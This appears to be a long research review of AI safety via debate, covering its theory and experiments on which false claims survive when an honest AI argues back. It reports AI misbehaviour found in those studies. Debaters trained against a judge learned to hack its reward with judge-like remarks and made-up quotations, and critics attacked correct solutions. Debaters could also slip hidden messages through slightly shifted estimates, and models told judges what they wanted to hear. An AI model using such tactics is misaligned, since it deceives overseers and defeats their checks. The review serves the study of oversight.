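Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge, so that their preferences could be compared with those of the AI judges. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last, so the AI judges were probably responding to something the graduates did not value. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which makes it hard to say whether the AI judges' preferences were mistaken or just different.

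## Which false claims should survive a debate, according to theory?

The central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is that lying to the judge is harder than exposing a lie. Debate can work as a method of oversight only if this is true. If it is, an AI that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honesty wins, and a judge who knows far less than the debaters can still pick the right answer. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in practice, but their reasoning suggests which falsehoods should be hard to refute.

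### How a dispute narrows to one check

A judge can decide a debate without hearing everything relevant to the question. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins, even though nobody has mentioned beaches or prices. Each debater looks for the weakest point in the other's case, because one serious flaw is enough to win. If a strong opponent doesn't challenge a point, the judge has some reason to think it is sound.

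Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and Alice says 26, though the right number is 25.

1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are really 10.
2. Bob points to the upper half as the false one.
3. Alice splits that half again, claiming 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99. The second figure should be 4, so Bob points to it.
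4. They continue until they disagree about a single number, such as 91.
5. The judge checks 91 and finds that it is 7 × 13, so Alice loses.

The judge has done some addition and checked one number. Alice could have put the extra prime anywhere, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so at each stage at least one half must contain an error. A range of 100 numbers needs at most seven halvings, and a range of a trillion needs about 40. If all of Alice's counts had been true, Bob would have had no false one to point to.

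With perfect debaters, the same approach works for much harder problems. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. The amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so each doubling adds about the same small amount.

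These proofs describe what perfect debaters would do, but they don't show that training produces such debaters or that people judge as reliably as an algorithm.

### Which falsehoods break the assumptions

The argument assumes that the judge can see the decisive fact, so it doesn't cover claims that nobody can check. If nobody ever reveals how a coin landed, two AIs can't usefully debate whether it shows heads. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. That doesn't help when the judge has to choose between two definite answers, such as whether a share price will rise or fall.

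A popular misconception may survive a debate when the judge shares it. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both AIs accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing judges who are less prone to this bias, training them, or taking a majority vote. But a vote removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. If 60% of people hold a misconception, a majority of 101 randomly chosen judges will also hold it about 98% of the time.

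A judge may not be able to follow the last step of a debate about a technical falsehood. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether a "free functor" is unique. Both AIs agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. The researchers leave open whether people can do this reliably, and note that much human reasoning relies on concepts nobody knows how to reduce to such steps.

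Whether an invented claim survives a debate depends partly on whether the opponent can recognise it as false. A much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways its opponent can't refute, so Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same model. A copy that knows the capital of Vanuatu can immediately reject an invented one, such as Port Alba. But it can't prove that a private letter was made up if neither AI has any record to show the judge.

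A selectively true argument contains no false statement to attack, so the opponent has to point out what is missing. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows why the rules of a debate must allow this. Two AIs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different answers by revealing six pixels in total to the judge, an image classifier. They could choose the pixels but couldn't lie about them. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the AIs chose the pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest AI won 88.9% of the time.

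The liar did best when it passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. The researchers think this is because the AIs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest AI couldn't show the judge an empty spot where a real 8 would have a stroke.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the error, but debaters can't always locate the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, before human judges. They found that the dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

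Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs all of them. The chance that every step is right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the argument is probably flawed even though no single step looks suspicious. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

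Checking more steps helps little. Suppose a judge thinks such an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step. After 100 different steps have passed, the judge should be only 53% confident that it is sound, and after 500 steps only 67%. The judge needs nearly 950 checks to reach 95%.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks another claim, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false. The debater asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. One of these assertions must be wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater defends each assertion the same way, using further claims that seem as likely to be true as false. After two rounds there are four steps, one of them wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right. Unlike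 the independent steps above, these can't all be right, but a judge who samples a few will rarely notice the difference.

An honest debater may be certain that an argument's conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If the opponent claims that the number has no factor below some point and none above it, the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. Identifying the false one could require finding a factor, which may take more computing power than anyone has.

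The honest debater can then only insist that something in the argument must be wrong, but a liar can say the same about a long honest argument. Honest arguments about the physics problems were long too. In one example, less than half of the argument took about 30 steps, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or stays correct unless many steps are wrong. Suppose a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong. If the argument has failed, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has at least about an 88% chance of finding a wrong one.

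### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making the debater write out every step. In the simplest version, Alice writes the full argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The 2018 proof assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper proves that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against a liar with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

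Some steps can depend on human opinion. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of its flawed methods. She also has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob challenges her, a group of people look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters agree with her.

The guarantee holds only if a person with enough time could check the whole argument, so it doesn't cover some of what an AI may know. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a short computation for an AI can become far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. The guarantee also requires that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a different conclusion.

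The remaining condition is that the debaters predict people's judgements accurately. In the proof, human judgement defines which steps are right, so if most people share a misconception about a step, an AI that predicts them well can win by agreeing with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to judges who are wrong about some questions.

### Estimating where the error might be

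*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. Finally, the judge checks one small claim. Alice gains or loses points in proportion to the size of Bob's error, depending on whether she was right about its direction.

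Suppose Alice's argument for a false claim has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and it takes ten rounds of halving to reach a single step. Bob knows the claim is false but not why, so he gives each half a 50% chance of being true. Whichever half Alice picks, he gives each of its halves 75%, then 87.5%, and so on up to about 99.9% for a single step. If Alice says this last estimate is too low, she gains about 0.001 points when the judge finds the step correct, which happens 1,023 times in 1,024. She loses about 0.999 points the one time it is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. To come out ahead, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is.

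The researchers prove that Bob can make good enough estimates without using much more computing power than Alice if each claim splits into only a few parts. But Bob can cast doubt on every step of an honest argument, so an honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies will still support it even if just under a sixth of all the studies turn out worthless.

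Mathematical proofs are often unstable, because one wrong step can ruin them. When a proof is unstable, the method may reject it even if it is correct, but a dishonest prover still gains no advantage on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a proof-checking language, and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

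The guarantee also requires the prover to know the answers to the smaller claims. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It doesn't address systematic human errors. A version dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

### Steering a judge who reaches the right verdict

These guarantees cover the verdict, not everything else a judge may come to believe during a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The AI can choose true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked the judge to decide what caused the damage. The verdict is right and every statement is accurate, but the judge may form a belief about the cause that neither debater defended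 or challenged.

Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for the 2023 version of debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step. The rules have to tolerate small errors because even honest estimates are slightly off. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting every estimate slightly up or slightly down. Until the message is clear, the information in it grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift. If Alice halves the shift, she needs about four times as many steps, but a long debate has enough of them.

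Bob could partly remedy this by also challenging the average shift over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps would let him catch a shift about ten times smaller than he could catch in one step, but the judge would have to do more checking.

The proof measures how much information the debate reveals about a hidden question. It doesn't show that a judge would believe something false, which the researchers mention only as another goal a debater might have. Still, it suggests how selectively true arguments could survive a debate. An opponent trying to win has little reason to correct a misleading impression that doesn't affect the verdict.

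### How many checks a person would need

Some researchers try to do without the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents methods by which a single AI can prove its answer to a judge, even when some steps depend on human judgement. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask how often a person who checks a single AI's claim would accept a false one. They use two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person performs it correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly. In the worst case, every badly performed check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most:

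1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

A false claim has to pass every check, so these chances multiply.

Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no clashes, which means that the schedule meets 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks just one, checking a random requirement misses the problem 99% of the time. If the person checking does 90% of checks correctly, the bad schedule can pass a check up to 99.1% of the time. It then takes 332 checks to bring its chance of acceptance below 5%. A good schedule must also pass all 332 checks, and the person could wrongly reject it at any of them.

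The same formula shows how hard it is to find the error in an obfuscated argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the person checking them never makes a mistake, it takes almost 3,000 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the argument below 5%. This is more than the number of steps because random selection means some steps get checked more than once.

Checks that catch errors more often help far more. One example is a quick random test for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), which a wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person doing five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for a person who redid the whole multiplication once. Redoing the multiplication is more thorough, but it takes more steps and so gives the person more chances to make a mistake. These figures assume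 rates of human error that the researchers haven't measured.

In simulations where an AI did the checking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the answers. Haiku accepted 9% when Sonnet was told that the checker was a smaller model, though the increase could be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, Sonnet gave its own answers, and Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones without any change but only 25% of the right ones. Haiku chose what to ask instead of following prescribed checks, so the mathematical guarantee didn't apply. But the result fits the concern about technical falsehoods, since a judge who can't assess an AI's replies gains little from questioning it.

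### Predictions for each kind of claim

| False claim or argument | Debate should defeat it if | It may survive if |
|---|---|---|
| Invented error | The opponent knows the truth and can show the judge a source | The judge hears only one AI's word against another's |
| Selectively true argument | The opponent knows what is missing and can say so | The false impression doesn't affect the verdict |
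| Technical falsehood | The dispute narrows to a step that a layperson can check | The step needs expert judgement, or nobody can locate the error |
| Popular misconception | The judge accepts each step of the rebuttal | The judge is mistaken about the final step |
| Uncheckable claim | The judge may answer that nobody knows | The judge has to pick a definite answer |

Invented claims should usually lose the most persuasive power when the AI faces an opponent. An AI arguing alone can give Port Alba a harbour and a history, but an opponent with an atlas can refute all of it in one sentence. Arguments that are true but leave out one key fact, such as the car's failing gearbox, should often fail almost as quickly. When the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, the rules have to let the opponent challenge that step. Barnes and Christiano added such a rule after finding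 that dishonest debaters could mislead with claims that were each correct.

Debate may expose some technical falsehoods but not others. The false proof that 2 = 1 should lose, because the dispute narrows to a division by *a* − *b*, and the judge only has to notice that *a* − *b* is zero. A false diagnosis may be harder to refute if the honest side's best reason is a pattern learned from thousands of patients. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often trust their concepts because of experience, which they can't turn into steps that a layperson could check.

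A misconception that the judge shares doesn't have to survive a debate either. A judge may believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon but still accept the wall's width, the Moon's distance and the arithmetic showing that the wall is too narrow to see from there. However, the surer the judge is of the misconception, the stronger the rebuttal has to be.

The misconceptions most likely to survive a debate should be those in which the judge is wrong about the smallest point in dispute, such as a single step in the proof that 0.999… equals 1. More rounds can't narrow the dispute further, and if most judges make the same mistake, training an AI on their verdicts would teach it to defend that mistake.

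## Which false claims survive when an honest AI argues back?

In theory, an opponent should defeat a false claim if it can lead the judge to a fact the judge can check. Researchers have tested this with claims about subjects ranging from short-story plots to competition mathematics. In the main experiments with human judges, the false side won 12% to 42% of debates. The experiments also differed in their judges and rules, so the kind of claim may explain only part of that range.

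### Claims about a text the judge cannot see

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposing answers until the judge chose to stop. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team.

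Because the stories were fiction, judges could only guess at first. They eventually chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. Consultants assigned the wrong answer won 40% of the time, while debaters assigned it won 16%.

Verified quotations mattered a lot because they let the judge check part of a claim about a story the judge couldn't read. The software highlighted any passage that a debater had copied word for word from the story, so the judge knew it was genuine. A dishonest debater could still quote selectively, but the honest one could then quote the missing passage. In consultancy there is no opponent to do this, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant.

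Judges reached the wrong verdict in about two dozen debates, often for several reasons. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of these debates, and the judge overlooked a clear argument in 38%. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Far fewer errors came from questions that depended on fine differences in meaning or on guesses beyond the text.

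*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used similar stories with AI debaters. Its 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no argument. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

A program marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. They warn that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell which version was real. Their results therefore apply only where debaters can show the judge genuine evidence.

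### When the judge can see everything

Debate helps less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested AI judges on tasks including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. One question was how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. A judge can work out the answer, 5, without hearing any argument.

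On tasks like this, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Some of debate's success with stories may therefore come from supplying missing evidence rather than exposing bad arguments.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Judges had no opinion about the stories, but people often have opinions about public controversies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources.

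Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which the AI argued unopposed. When the AI argued for the false answer in a consultancy, the share of judges who gave that answer rose from 39% to 63%. In debates, the share who gave the false answer fell from 37% to 30%.

False claims that went unopposed misled judges with mainstream views the most. Among these judges, 60% of those who were right at first switched after a consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 39% of the sceptics. In debates, both groups improved by about 7 points.

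These results are weaker evidence about popular misconceptions than their subject, COVID-19, suggests. The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, 64% and 62%, so a person's general view of COVID-19 hardly predicted whether they judged a specific claim correctly. Many of the claims are about details that neither group had a settled view on, such as how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones.

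The judges' confidence in each answer is a better guide to which false claims survive. Debate corrected 62% of the mistakes judges had made with less than 40% confidence, but only 33% of those made with at least 70% confidence. This fits the prediction that misconceptions survive when the judge shares them.

Debate also has a drawback for judges who start out wrong, because one of the debaters defends their mistake. Consultants who argued for the truth persuaded mistaken judges 75% of the time. But judges can't know in advance which consultants are telling the truth, and those who argued for a falsehood succeeded half the time against judges who started out right.

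After debates, AI judges with no assigned beliefs scored 69.8%, about the same as people. Those told to adopt the background and views of particular people scored 78.5%.

### Specialist science

The study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each question paired a true statement with a false one that the researchers had written to sound equally plausible. In a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned such flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then decided they were not viable.

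In one debate on this question, the honest AI pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers at supersonic speed. Its opponent replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject this reply immediately. Other judges have only the two AIs' conflicting claims to go on, because participants were not allowed to look anything up and the debaters had no verified quotations.

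The project involved 507 people in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a single AI, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%.

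The improvement among the 92 judges is unlikely to be chance, but their accuracy started below 50%, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Another 232 people read a debate about their question before discussing it with other people or with AI models. The debate raised their accuracy less, from 51% to 59%. Of all 324 people, 41% chose the false statement after reading the debate.

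False claims survived debate more often when judges held mistaken general beliefs about the topic. The researchers first asked the 92 judges about each topic in general, such as whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Among judges who got this right, debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 62% to 70%. Among those who got it wrong, accuracy rose more, from 20% to 44%, but the false statement still won 56% of their debates.

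Results varied more among AI judges. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so an honest debater could help them little, but a dishonest one could mislead them.

The researchers also told some AI judges to hold the mistaken general view. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These figures may partly reflect how strictly each model followed its instructions, which were both to keep its assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

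These claims test only part of what makes a technical falsehood hard to refute, because the judges lacked specialist knowledge but the questions required no long chain of reasoning. In that respect, the false claims resemble invented errors about obscure subjects.

### Questions without an agreed answer

On a moral question, nobody can say which side is false, but one debater may still be arguing for something it doesn't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 300 dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

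Models won more often when they defended the view they had given earlier, in both debate and consultancy. An honest debater might therefore have an advantage even without a decisive fact to point to. But the judge was also a language model and may have shared many of the debaters' moral views, which would have made those views easier to defend.

GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model and rated those that went against the model's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards well-made arguments could therefore favour the less sincere side. When given a description of the judge, models also tended to choose the side the judge seemed likely to favour over the one they had endorsed. An AI that can choose its position may therefore tell the judge what the judge wants to hear, and debate then helps only if the other AI disagrees.

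### Code, logic and mathematics

Researchers can test wrong answers to technical problems exactly, because software can check which answers are right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had an AI solve programming problems and logic puzzles. A second AI, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the first AI defended its solution without a critic.

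In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, accuracy changed by about 1 point, which could be chance.

The critic helped only when it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its critique. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, seemed to rely on the critic instead of checking. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

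*When does debate help a weak judge?* also included mathematics problems, where a one-sided defence could be worse than no argument. Judges' scores ranged from 0 to 1 and gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions. One Qwen model scored 0.64 when it saw only the solution, 0.54 after the solver defended it, and 0.71 with a critic's opening message.

The judge missed some errors because the critic missed them too. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge correctly classified 88% of solutions when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic and judge came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

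Julian Michael, who co-wrote the 2023 study of hidden stories, objected in a comment that this isn't really debate. The critic could agree with the solver, and neither AI had to defend something it thought false. The experiments therefore show how well a critic catches honest mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do against an AI trying to deceive.

### When debate supplies the reward

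Debate was originally designed to train AI systems, and during training the side arguing for a false claim can learn what persuades the judge. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions, and the model earned rewards when the judge accepted them. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised each solution and earned rewards when the judge rejected it.

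Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. It inserted remarks into its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge accepted more and more solutions, but the share that were correct fell after an early peak of 72.6%.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the actual answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed just under half the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

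In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver went back to giving correct answers, presumably because that was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

The most successful false claim in this setting was that a correct solution is wrong. Critics learned to raise trivial objections to the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics also made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge often accepted these claims, even though it could see the solution. The program that verified quotations in the story experiments would have caught the made-up ones.

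*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with other models. The solver became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. Some first said that a solution appeared correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

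A false criticism may be easy to defend because it commits the critic to very little. A critic can call a proof incomplete without offering a better one. When Xu and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-4, bare denials similarly worked better than specific wrong answers.

### The claim, the judge or the rules?

The table compares the experiments in which one side defended a true answer and the other a false one. The first figure in each pair is accuracy before or without any argument, and the second is accuracy after the argument.

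| Claims | Judges | One side unopposed | Debate | False side won debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, 2023 | People | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% | 16% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% | 12% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | AI | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% | 24% |
| COVID-19 | People | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% | 30% |
| Specialist science | People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% | 42% |
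| Specialist science | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% | 21% |

The false side won most often on specialist science, but debate improved judges' accuracy least on COVID-19, where they had more right answers to begin with.

In all four comparisons with human judges, final accuracy was 9 or 10 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. If arguing back worked much better against some kinds of falsehood than others, we would expect this gap to vary more. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the science judges in the two conditions started 10 points apart, and the consultancy figures average over true and false answers.

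The evidence that the judge matters is stronger, because several judges saw debates on the same scientific claims. People and GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while Gemma 3 4B became much less accurate. The rules matter too. Verified quotations probably explain much of the difference between the stories and the scientific claims, but no experiment here tested the same scientific claims with and without such quotations.

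### Would better debaters or better rules close the gap?

Supporters of debate reply that the honest side often lost because it argued badly. Many of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded fit this explanation. In their study, judges were right 78% of the time when GPT-4 debated and 84% when skilled people did. In consultancy, however, skilled people misled judges more than GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that more persuasive AIs made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training debaters also made judges more accurate.

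All three studies used hidden stories, where the honest debater could quote the evidence. The mathematics experiments are less encouraging because their critics became more persuasive partly by bluffing. Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. It learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Finding an error may therefore not be enough if the judge is hard to persuade or can't follow the explanation.

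Other supporters propose changing the rules. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for objections the solver can show are baseless, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. But a short limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error, which would matter most when the false claim is technical.

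Extra rounds seem to help only some judges. They made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In those by Kenton and colleagues, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the weakness of the judge that could not reason at length, but did not help the standard judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, selected whichever of up to 20 solutions a judge rated highest. This lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed the problem, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further, but the experiment used only ten coding questions.

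More elaborate forms of debate are mostly untested. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate, in which one AI estimates how likely each part of the other's argument is to be true. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

Another proposal is to use several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined people's answers into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes. Group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after. Discussion after the debate added nothing, and voting did not significantly help AI judges.

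Voting helped mainly when most of the group already had the right general view of the topic. Those groups reached 86% accuracy, compared with 70% for single judges with the right view. Groups in which most people had the wrong view reached only 44%, the same as single judges who shared it. A false claim that fits what most judges already believe can therefore survive both an honest opponent and a majority vote.
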